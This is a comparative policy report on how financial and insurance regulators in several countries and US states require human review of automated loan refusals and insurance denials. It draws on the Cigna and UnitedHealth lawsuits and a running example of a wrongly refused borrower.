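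MAS consulted on draft guidelines on AI risk management from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Under the final guidelines, firms should meet the expectations on governance and risk assessment from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet those on human oversight, testing, fairness and explainability, Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) reports.

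The guidelines set out three steps for scaling oversight to risk. A firm first inventories its AI systems, recording what each may do and who is accountable for it. It then assesses the risk of each use, including the harm that poor performance could cause and how autonomous the system is. Finally, it chooses controls that match the risk.

The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) says basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for tasks like drafting emails, summarising internal meetings or designing marketing material. It says uses like credit decisions and insurance underwriting need closer scrutiny and stronger controls, partly because a biased system could unfairly deny people a service.

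According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, the November draft named impact, complexity and reliance as the factors to weigh. Dana's refusal would rank high on at least impact and reliance. A wrong result would lose her a loan, and the bank relies on the model entirely because nobody reviews its result before the letter goes out. If an officer reviewed refusals properly, reliance would fall and the bank could justify lighter controls elsewhere.

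MAS lets firms decide how many refusals people should review. In the draft, MAS was more specific about the quality of the review and expected firms to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue, and to document reviews and interventions. A bank that followed the draft would therefore have to consider its reviewers' workload as well as their authority.

Proportionality appeals to firms with hundreds of AI tools. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a rejected loan may warrant human judgement while an agent assembling documents within tight limits may not. He welcomes the MAS approach for this reason. But each bank assesses its own risk, and it has a commercial interest in rating a cheap process as low-risk. MAS will have to compare firms to notice when one has underrated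 its risks.

On 20 March 2026 MAS published a toolkit that gives Singapore's large firms some help in interpreting these expectations. MAS developed it with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and others. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes an operational handbook as the toolkit's central part. MAS has also published a framework with the industry for controlling AI agents while they run (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*), and it plans to consult on further guidance on agents in 2027.

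Under the guidelines, the bank remains responsible for the income software even if a supplier built it. If the bank can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the software. The guidelines don't give Dana any rights of her own, but Singapore's privacy law lets her ask the bank to correct its record of her salary. That law also requires the bank to make a reasonable effort to use accurate data when it makes a decision about her.

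### Hong Kong: stricter for generative AI

Hong Kong's two main financial regulators each published a circular on generative AI in 2024. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, issued its circular on 19 August. The HKMA expects banks to use human-in-the-loop oversight in the early stage of a customer-facing application, so that a person checks that the output is accurate and not misleading. Banks should also, as far as practicable, let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for human intervention. Where an opt-out isn't possible, banks should give customers a way to request a review.

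The Securities and Futures Commission, which regulates brokers and fund managers, followed on 12 November 2024. It treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses of generative language models. A person should check that the output is factually accurate before it reaches the user. The concern is that a client may buy shares because of a fact the model invented.

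The circulars cover generative AI, which the American model risk guidance leaves out. Hong Kong's approach protects customers better in the short run, at least if the checks are genuine. The HKMA's reference to an "early stage" also lets banks reduce the checks once they have evidence that the application works, though the circular sets no threshold for that.

Dana's bank used an ordinary scoring model to refuse her, which the 2024 circular doesn't cover. The HKMA's November 2019 principles do apply, since they deal with big data analytics and AI in general. Under them, the HKMA expects banks to give customers a way to enquire about automated decisions and request a review. In Hong Kong, Dana could therefore ask for a review, but this supervisory expectation doesn't give her a legal right to one.

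Since the circulars, the HKMA has concentrated on supervised experiments, running a sandbox in which banks test generative AI before offering it more widely. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a voluntary model framework in June 2024. It lists assessing creditworthiness for automated financial decisions among the higher-risk uses and recommends a human in the loop for high-risk AI. Confusingly, it calls human-on-the-loop oversight "human-in-command".

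### India: recommendations to the central bank

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) set up the FREE-AI committee on the responsible and ethical use of AI in finance. The committee's August 2025 report contains seven guiding principles and 26 recommendations. One principle, "People First", is that AI should support human decisions but defer to human judgement.

The committee wanted boards to approve an AI policy and firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems. It recommended strong governance with human oversight for AI that can make financial decisions autonomously, especially in medium- and high-risk uses, but did not propose that a person approve every loan.

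The committee also suggested that supervisors tolerate an AI system's first mistake if the firm had proper safeguards in place. This could encourage banks to report faults early, but it could also leave the first group of wrongly refused borrowers with little official support unless leniency towards the bank comes with a remedy for them.

AI was uncommon among Indian lenders at the time of the report. In an RBI survey of 612 supervised institutions, about 21% were using or developing it. This helps explain why the committee worried about holding back adoption as well as harm.

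The recommendations do not bind banks until the RBI turns them into directions. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, whose main duties apply from May 2027, will require banks and other organisations to ensure that personal data are complete, accurate and consistent if they are likely to use the data for a decision that affects the person. If Dana lived in India, she could then complain that the bank had relied on a wrong salary and have it corrected, but the Act gives her no right to a human decision.

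### Japan: a discussion paper

Japan's financial regulator has so far chosen to talk with firms rather than set AI-specific requirements. The Financial Services Agency's *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026), published in March, revises a first version from a year earlier. Its subtitle describes it as a preliminary outline of issues for promoting the sound use of AI in finance. It draws on a 2024 survey to discuss uses such as making office work more efficient and serving customers.

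The first version warned that firms risked falling behind by not trying AI at all. Many supervisors mention innovation, but few treat caution as a danger so openly. The agency generally held that existing financial law, which applies whatever technology a firm uses, already covered most of the problems.

That position is defensible where a firm's existing duties are clear. A Japanese lender has to assess a borrower's ability to repay, whether a person or a model does the work. But those duties exist mainly to stop reckless lending, so they do little for someone like Dana, who was refused a loan. In Japan she could have her salary data corrected under the privacy law and apply again, but the bank would decide whether an employee looked at the new application.

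## What do Canada, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya require?

When an automated system refuses a loan, Quebec and South Africa give the borrower a right to be heard. Brazil gives the borrower a right to have the refusal reviewed, though the review may also be automated. In Kenya, the borrower can demand a new decision that is not fully automated. Canada's federal supervisor gives borrowers no such rights and concentrates on how banks and insurers manage their models.

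### Being heard, getting a review, getting a person

Suppose Dana writes to her bank that it has her salary wrong. If she only has a right to be heard, the bank must let her make her case, but it has no express duty to decide again. A court might infer a duty to consider her letter, since a hearing is pointless otherwise.

If she has a right to review, the bank must decide again, but it may rerun the same model, which will return the same 12% unless somebody has corrected the salary. A right to review by a person requires an employee to take part in the new decision, and the employee might notice the parental leave.

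| Text | Status | What Dana can ask for | Must a person act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: federal guideline E-23 | Guidance, from 1 May 2027 | Nothing | People manage the model, not her case |
| Quebec: privacy law, section 12.1 | Binding since 22 September 2023 | To submit observations | An employee able to review the decision must receive them |
| Quebec: financial regulator's AI guideline | Guidance, from 1 May 2027 | An explanation, and access to a person | Yes, but not necessarily to reconsider |
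| Brazil: data protection law, Article 20 | Binding since September 2020 | A review | No |
| South Africa: data protection law, section 71 | Binding; firms had to comply from 1 July 2021 | To make representations | Not stated |
| Kenya: data protection law, section 35 | Binding since November 2019 | Reconsideration, or a new decision | Yes, if she asks for a new decision |

The four statutes draw heavily on EU data protection law, including Article 22 of the GDPR. As in EU law, the main limit is that these rights cover only decisions a machine makes alone, so a lender whose officer confirmed the refusal of Dana's application would argue that she has none of them.

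### Canada: the model gets the attention

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* sets out how they should manage model risk from 1 May 2027. The 2017 version covered only deposit-takers, so the guideline will apply to insurers for the first time. OSFI gave firms about twenty months to prepare, although they had asked for three years.

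E-23 provides for human-in-command oversight. An owner coordinates the model's development and upkeep, a reviewer independent of the developers tests it, and an approver decides whether the business may use it. E-23 does not require a person to review individual decisions.

A bank should rate the risk of each model. The model's autonomy, its complexity, unreliable input data and its effect on customers can each raise the rating. The rating determines how thoroughly the reviewer tests the model, how senior the approver must be and how closely staff monitor the results. For autonomous models, the bank should also consider "alternative controls", which OSFI leaves it to design. For example, the bank could send every score between 8% and 15% to a person.

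Adding a human reviewer does little to lower a model's risk rating. OSFI wants the rating to reflect inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, so a bank whose officers confirmed every refusal would still have to test its credit model just as rigorously. The bank could argue that the officers lower the inherent risk by making the model less autonomous, but that would be hard to defend if each officer confirms eighty files a day. In Singapore, by contrast, proper human review can reduce a bank's assessed reliance on the model.

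OSFI lists excessive overrides among the reasons to retire a model. If credit officers keep overruling a model, it is probably wrong about something. But overrides can only reveal a problem if somebody reviews the files. Nobody reviewed refusals at Dana's bank, so it would have counted no overrides however badly the income software performed.

E-23 also covers more software than the new American guidance, which leaves out generative AI. In its replies to the consultation, OSFI said its principles do not vary with the modelling technique and that it had deliberately kept the definition of a model broad. The software that misread Dana's statements could therefore fall under E-23 even if it ran on a generative model. Buying the software from a supplier would not loosen the requirements, since OSFI declined to make allowances for suppliers that withhold documentation or to add a general grace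 period for validating their updates after deployment.

Borrowers benefit from this only indirectly. *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management*, by the law firm Blakes, noted that only Quebec's private-sector privacy law expressly addressed automated decisions. A federal bill that included a proposed AI act died before the 2025 election.

### Quebec: observations to someone who can review

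Section 12.1 of Quebec's privacy law for businesses requires a business that bases a decision exclusively on automated processing to tell the person so, no later than when it announces the decision (Québec Official Publisher, *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector*, 1993). If the person asks, the business must also tell them what personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and that they can have the information corrected. The section came into force on 22 September 2023, according to Fasken's *Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector Annotated*.

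The lender must then give Dana the opportunity to submit observations to an employee "who is in a position to review the decision". A call-centre agent who can only log complaints would not qualify. But section 12.1 does not require the employee to review the decision, so the lender could read her observations, leave the refusal unchanged, and claim to have complied.

Dana has a stronger argument under section 11, which requires a business to ensure that personal information is up to date and accurate when it uses the information to make a decision about someone. The business had the wrong salary for her when it refused her. It must also keep the information for at least a year after the decision, so she could check it.

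Quebec's section 12.1 applies to decisions however minor, so it covers a refused discount as well as a refused loan. But it doesn't restrict automation, so a lender can leave refusals to software without needing an exception, as it would under the GDPR. Federal privacy law governs banks, so the Quebec rights are most secure against lenders that the province regulates, such as its financial cooperatives.

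The province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, would like to go further. In *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), the short version of its five-year report, it doubts that individual control protects people well enough when organisations have so much more power than they do. It recommends an algorithmic impact analysis for AI systems intended to make automated decisions about people, and it wants the law to state that inferences from profiling are personal information. If lawmakers agreed, Dana could argue that the 12% itself was open to correction, whereas Colorado's law doesn't allow scores to be corrected.

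### Quebec's guideline for financial firms

The Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF) regulates Quebec's financial sector. Its *Guideline for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is supervisory guidance that supplements its guideline on model risk. The AI guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, the same day as E-23. It covers authorised insurers, financial services cooperatives, trust companies and deposit institutions (Décary-Kostiw, Morisset and Godbout, *Quebec's AMF Issues Guideline on the Use of AI for Financial Institutions*, 2026).

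Under the final French text, published in the AMF's *Bulletin de l'Autorité des marchés financiers* (2026), each institution should make one senior manager accountable for all its AI systems. The text mentions human-in-the-loop oversight only as an example. If a system has a high risk rating and the institution lacks some of the information needed to assess it, the institution should limit how staff use the system, for instance by having a person analyse the results. This is an odd safeguard because the reviewer would probably lack the same information.

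The expectations about customers are more useful to Dana. An institution should explain a decision clearly and simply if an AI system made it *or recommended it* to an employee. Dana would therefore get her explanation even if an officer had confirmed the refusal, in which case section 12.1 might no longer apply.

The AMF also expects institutions to tell clients that they can ask for a person, and to have that person step in promptly. It doesn't ask that this person be able to change a decision. The passage directly follows one about telling clients when they are communicating with an AI system, so the regulator may have been thinking more of chatbots than of refused loans. The guideline will also affect insurance distributors. In *AI in Insurance* (2026), the Chambre de l'assurance, the industry's self-regulatory body, expects it to reach insurance firms that already use AI tools every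 day.

For each AI system, the institution should list the variables it may not use because they would be discriminatory, including proxies. Quebec's human rights charter prohibits discrimination based on sex or pregnancy. A few months of parental-leave pay could easily act as a proxy for either, so an institution that drew up its list carefully would have a reason to examine the income software before anyone complained.

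### Brazil: a review without a reviewer

Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, lets a person request a review of solely automated decisions that affect her interests, including decisions that define her credit profile. Silva and Cruz distinguish this right from the right to an explanation, which is in the article's first paragraph. A company can withhold trade secrets from the explanation, but the data protection authority may then audit its system for discrimination.

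The original law of August 2018 required a natural person to carry out the review. A provisional measure, a presidential decree with immediate legal force, removed that requirement in December 2018. Congress restored it when converting the measure into ordinary law, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph containing it. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018) dates the conversion to 8 July 2019.

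The government began its reasons for the veto by saying that requiring human review would make many current business models unviable (Mayer Brown, 2019). In the veto message, it also predicted harm to credit risk analysis and the supply of consumer credit. Congress let the veto stand. As a result, another machine may now do the review, according to *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD*, an article from Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company.

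The cost argument seems overstated, because only people who object need a reviewer. If a lender refuses 100,000 applications a month, 1% of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes fifteen minutes, the lender needs 250 hours of work a month, or fewer than two full-time employees. A tiny lender with thin margins might still struggle, but the vetoed paragraph would have let the data protection authority consider a company's size and processing volume.

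Once the bank had corrected Dana's salary, rerunning the automated decision would be enough for her. Like South Korea's recalculation, a rerun would do little for a borrower whose data are accurate but who missed payments during a long hospital stay.

Maranhão, a scholar at the University of São Paulo, and co-authors argue that Brazil's rules on automated decisions differ from the EU's, partly because of how lawmakers worded the right to review. Under Brazil's rules, a bank doesn't need to fit its automatic refusals into a list of exceptions, but it must be ready to review any of them. Brazil's 2011 law on credit histories already gave people in the credit register a similar right to ask a lender to review a purely automated decision, and it doesn't mention a human reviewer either.

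The pending AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would restore human review for some decisions. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text would give people affected by high-risk AI the right to an explanation, to contest the result and to human review, taking account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology. That qualification could become as contentious as Colorado's "commercially reasonable". Borrowers would have these rights only if credit scoring counts as high-risk. The 2023 draft listed credit scoring by name, but senators reworked the list, so how much the bill helps someone like Dana will depend on the list's final wording.

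### South Africa: creditworthiness by name

Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) prohibits decisions with legal consequences or substantial effects if they are based solely on automated processing intended to profile someone. It lists creditworthiness among the things such a profile might cover, so credit scoring is almost certainly included. The wording, including the creditworthiness example, comes from the EU's 1995 data protection directive, the GDPR's predecessor.

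The prohibition has a wide exception for decisions connected with making or performing a contract. The bank needs no further safeguards if it grants the customer's request, but if it refuses, it must take "appropriate measures" to protect the customer's interests. Unlike in the EU, the bank does not have to show that automation was necessary. A law or an industry code of conduct with its own safeguards can also permit automated decisions.

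Under the contract exception, appropriate measures require the bank to let Dana make representations about the decision and to give her enough information about the underlying logic to make them properly. She needs that information because she can answer with a payslip only if she knows what income the bank used. But section 71 doesn't specify who must read her reply, or require anyone to decide again.

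POPIA protects companies and other legal entities as well as people. If a bank used a scoring model to refuse a small incorporated bakery an overdraft, the bakery could use section 71 but not Article 22 of the GDPR. Section 71 is narrower than Article 22 in that it covers only profiling. If software at Dana's bank had rejected her because her face didn't match her passport, the bank could argue that it had checked her identity without building a profile.

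South Africa's National Credit Act gives credit applicants the right to request a written statement of the dominant reason for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Supervisors are still gathering information on AI. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority and the Prudential Authority published a joint report in November 2025, which found much higher AI adoption among banks than insurers and created no new duties.

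### Kenya: a new decision on request

Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR and has the same three exceptions. A lender would normally rely on the exception for contracts.

This statute sets out what happens after the refusal more precisely than the other three do. The lender must notify Dana in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that the decision was based solely on automated processing. She can then ask the lender to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not. The lender must consider any relevant information she sends, comply with her request, and tell her in writing what it did and what the outcome was.

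Dana should ask for the new decision, because "reconsider" might mean only another run of the model, as in Brazil. General regulations made in 2021 partly address this by requiring firms to ensure that people can obtain human intervention and express their point of view. Neither text defines how much the employee must do, and UK law doesn't either.

Section 35 also gives the lender a loose deadline, a "reasonable period", to respond. That may be acceptable for a four-year loan, but many Kenyans borrow small sums through their phones for a few days or weeks. A review the following month is little help to someone who needs to pay school fees within days.

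Enforcement against Kenyan lenders has dealt with cruder abuses than a lack of human review. In September 2023 the data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, the company behind two loan apps, nearly 3 million shillings for using contact details obtained from third parties to make threatening calls and send threatening messages. The case concerned how a lender pursued its borrowers, so it did not settle what a human reviewer must do with a refused application.

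## When must a person decide an insurance case?

The clearest requirement for a person to decide an insurance case applies when an American health insurer wants to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. California and a growing number of other states allow only a qualified clinician to refuse treatment on those grounds, and federal rules for private Medicare plans are similar. When insurers set prices or decide whom to cover, regulators mostly expect good governance and tests for discrimination instead.

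### Why a price and a refused claim get different treatment

Suppose Dana's 78-year-old father breaks his hip. His doctor asks his health insurer to pay for three weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The insurer's software predicts that patients like him need 14 days. A clinician who reads his file might see that he lives alone on the third floor without a lift, and conclude that he needs to stay longer. He needs the care now, so a successful appeal in two months would come too late.

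Suppose instead that a car insurer charges Dana $60 more than her neighbour. An employee could check her address and driving record, but he would need to compare thousands of customers to tell whether the pricing model overcharges people like her. In many lines of insurance, American insurers must also file their rates with the state and charge everyone those rates, so he couldn't lower her premium just because it seemed high.

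Underwriting fits this division less well. A life insurer that rejects someone with an unusual medical history could learn as much from a doctor's letter as a health insurer could. But regulators tend to group underwriting with pricing, so the applicant often has no right to a human decision.

The EU's AI Act almost reverses these priorities, with its strict duties for life and health insurance pricing but not for health claims.

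### What California requires

California's SB 1120 has applied since 1 January 2025. It covers utilisation review, in which a health insurer checks whether treatment is medically necessary. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), allows only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional to deny or modify a request on medical grounds. That person must be competent in the specific clinical issues, so a doctor who knows nothing about rehabilitation should not decide a request for it.

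The software itself must not "deny, delay, or modify" care on medical grounds. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A clinician who approves the software's result without opening the file would not meet that duty.

AI can still collect records, compare a request with clinical guidelines and recommend an answer. But it may not rely solely on group data, so using a tool whose only inputs were the father's age and type of fracture would break the law. The insurer must also review the tool's accuracy periodically and let the state inspect the tool.

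Two older parts of the same statute make the human decision more useful. The first normally gives the insurer five business days to decide on planned or current treatment, and at most 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. The second requires the insurer, when it refuses, to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. That professional has a reason to read the file before refusing, because they may have to defend the decision to the doctor.

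### Can the software approve a request by itself?

Lawyers disagree about whether California allows automatic approvals. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read the law as requiring a clinician to make any determination of medical necessity, even one that leads to approval. One sentence in the statute supports this reading because it reserves a "determination of medical necessity" for licensed professionals without an exception for approvals.

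The rest of the statute, however, suggests that automatic approval is permissible, though no provision expressly allows it. The ban on decisions by software lists denying, delaying and modifying, but not approving. Another provision lets ordinary "health plan personnel" approve requests, without mentioning a licence. It would be strange if a clerk could approve the father's stay but a physician had to confirm the software's approval of it.

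Reviewing only denials takes far less work than reviewing every decision. Medicare Advantage plans, which are subject to federal rules instead of California's, decided nearly 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023 and denied 3.2 million, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. If each review took ten minutes, clinicians would need about 530,000 hours to check the denials and 8.3 million hours to check everything. Wrong approvals cost the insurer money, so it has a strong incentive to look for those itself.

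### Other states use weaker and stronger wording

In 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on health insurers' use of AI. Arizona's law requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Maryland also requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions, as the American Medical Association notes.

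Seven more states followed in 2026, and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) puts the total at more than a dozen. All the laws in the table are binding from their start dates.

| State | Start date | What must happen before a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | A licensed physician or health professional decides |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides; AI may do the initial review |
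| Alabama | 1 October 2026 | The insurer considers the patient's own history and circumstances, and discloses its use of AI |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews the denial |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A licensed health care provider reviews and approves the denial |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | A reviewer exercises independent medical judgment |
| Illinois | 1 January 2028 | A person reviews any "downcoding", which means paying for a cheaper service than the one billed |

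Several of these laws forbid insurers to use AI as the *sole* basis for a denial. An insurer could argue that a doctor who clicks to approve the AI's denial satisfies that wording. Washington's law makes that argument harder, because the reviewer must also evaluate the patient's clinical history, the provider's recommendation and individual circumstances, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. In Iowa, the insurer's review organisation must send a written statement of the reviewer's qualifications to the treating provider, but not to the patient, National Law Review reports.

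A Louisiana proposal would go further than most of these laws. According to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*, a physician would have to review all the medical records and sign each denial. If the patient appealed because the insurer had used AI, the insurer could not use AI in the later review.

### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. State insurance laws generally don't apply to these plans.

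Federal rules in force since 2024 require the plans to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient and to have a clinician review denials (RISE). CMS lets plans use AI to assist with prior authorization if the tools account for the patient's own condition (Holland & Knight, 2026).

In February 2024, CMS issued guidance to plans that covers a case much like the father's. A plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but it may not end the stay based on the prediction alone. It must consider the patient's current condition. If the father still cannot climb stairs on day 14, the plan may not end his stay just because the software predicted he would be ready to leave by then.

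CMS declined to add further AI safeguards in its rules for 2026 and left the subject to future rulemaking. A clinician must still review denials, but the agency has not written separate requirements for AI.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Two disputes over how insurers use doctors and software helped bring about the state laws. One concerns PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna that checks whether the procedure on a bill matches the patient's diagnosis. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the system flagged mismatches and Cigna's doctors then rejected those claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

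Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system let it approve correctly coded claims automatically. It also rejected the description of its doctors as denying claims without examining them.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied even that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one would matter little under SB 1120, which also covers any "other software tool" used for utilisation review.

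Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (31 March 2025) dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits but allowed three of the six named patients to continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans in members' interests and had competed unfairly. Their argument relies on Cigna's plan terms, which, as Courthouse News reports, called for a medical director to evaluate whether care was necessary.

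*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. The court has let part of the case proceed but has not found that Cigna's reviews were unlawful.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The other dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It draws on records of about six million patients, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry.

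The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family say that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the algorithm. They say they then paid for nearly a year of care themselves. The newsletter also cites internal naviHealth documents with a 2023 target to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and reports that staff who missed it risked discipline.

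The often repeated "90% error rate" is an allegation about appealed denials only. The complaint claims that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If those figures were right, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

UnitedHealth disputes that the software denies care. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians. According to the company, only these physicians can refuse coverage, and they do not rely on nH Predict when they do so.

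According to the same document, coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient should stay, though they set the final date themselves. Suppose the tool predicts 14 days for Dana's father and the coordinator schedules a review for day 13. A physician might decide the case independently, but the prediction would have influenced when the insurer began to question his stay.

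In February 2025, a federal court in Minnesota let patients proceed with two contract claims against UnitedHealth and dismissed their other claims. UnitedHealth's coverage documents promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, so the court must establish whether the company kept that promise. As in the Cigna case, the patients rely on the insurer's own documents. Such a promise can oblige an insurer to have a person decide, even without a law on AI.

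The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid its staff. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. The court has not decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions and will address that question later in the case.

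*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may change, as Elkins extended one deadline in September and asked the parties to propose changes to others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

### What the overturned denials show

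The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), found that the insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed.

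Out of every 100 denials, about 17 were reversed on appeal and 82 went unchallenged. The rate could be lower for the unchallenged denials, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and an appeal can bring in documents that the first reviewer never had. But new documents alone can't easily explain a 95% reversal rate. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) describes health insurers' objections to the report.

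NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures don't prove the allegations about nH Predict. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for advance approvals in May 2023, a year before the period the investigators examined. If that is right, and physicians made every denial as the company also says, the figures raise doubts about the physicians' reviews, and a law that only requires a doctor to decide would not have prevented these denials.

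Executives from Cigna and UnitedHealth have told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AI does not drive denials, PYMNTS reports.

### Car, home and other insurance

State legislators have concentrated on health insurance. A 2025 Florida bill, SB 794, would have required a qualified person to make any decision to deny an insurance claim, including property claims, but it failed. Legislators filed similar bills for the 2026 session, but RISE doesn't list Florida among the states that passed a law that year.

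Courts may address other lines of insurance sooner. The UnitedHealth discovery ruling could help people challenge AI decisions on other kinds of policies, according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). A homeowner whose policy promises an inspection by an adjuster could make much the same contract argument as Lokken's family. Without that promise, the homeowner would need another legal basis.

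### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

For most insurance decisions, American regulators rely on guidance that covers an insurer's whole use of AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state regulators, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and most states have since adopted a version of it. The bulletin explains how existing insurance law applies to AI. Regulators who adopt it expect each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems from design to retirement.

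The bulletin does not require a person to approve each decision. It lists the possible harm to consumers and how much people are involved in the final decision among the factors that determine how strict an insurer's controls should be. That makes sense if the people involved exercise judgment. But an insurer could use a nominal reviewer to justify lighter controls on its model, which would leave customers less protected than if it had admitted that the model decides alone.

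The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool for state examiners, and twelve states joined a pilot in 2026. The tool is a set of questions about how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs its systems, what its high-risk models do and where their data come from. It creates no new duty to have a person decide, but it could help an examiner discover that an insurer has counted a doctor who signs decisions in batches as human involvement.

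### Colorado and New York test for discrimination

Insurers can buy information that applicants never supplied, such as their shopping habits or credit history. Two states have paid particular attention to these external data because they can act as a proxy for race.

Colorado's 2021 insurance law bans unfair discrimination through external data and algorithms. Since November 2023, a regulation has required life insurers to govern their use of such data and algorithms, and the state extended it to private car and health insurers in October 2025. The regulation requires an insurer's board to oversee the governance framework, and the insurer to keep written policies and monitor its models. A 2023 draft on testing would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums between groups.

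New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance on underwriting and pricing in July 2024. Under it, an insurer should check whether its data or AI has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it should look for a legitimate explanation, and then for a less discriminatory way to achieve the same purpose.

One measure the department suggests is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's acceptance rate by another's. If an insurer accepts 90% of applicants in one group and 63% in another, the second group's ratio is 63 ÷ 90 = 0.7.

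Under the New York guidance, boards and senior managers are responsible for the insurer's AI systems, and the insurer should tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, including the external data behind them. Applicants who recognise an error can correct it, but the guidance does not entitle them to have an underwriter decide the case again.

### European and international guidance

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors on AI governance in August 2025. The opinion covers insurance uses that the AI Act neither bans nor classifies as high-risk, such as car insurance pricing and claims handling. It explains existing insurance law and adds no new requirements.

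EIOPA expects insurers to assign responsibility for human oversight throughout a system's life, with the board ultimately responsible, and to train the staff involved. The effort should match the risk. Insurers may use stronger human oversight to compensate for a model that is hard to explain, but this has the same weakness as the Quebec regulator's advice unless the claims handler can investigate the claim without the model.

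In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published an application paper on supervising AI. The paper advises supervisors on applying the IAIS's existing principles and does not bind insurers. It treats human oversight as part of governance, scaled to the risk, and also covers customer redress. It leaves national supervisors to decide which cases a person must handle.

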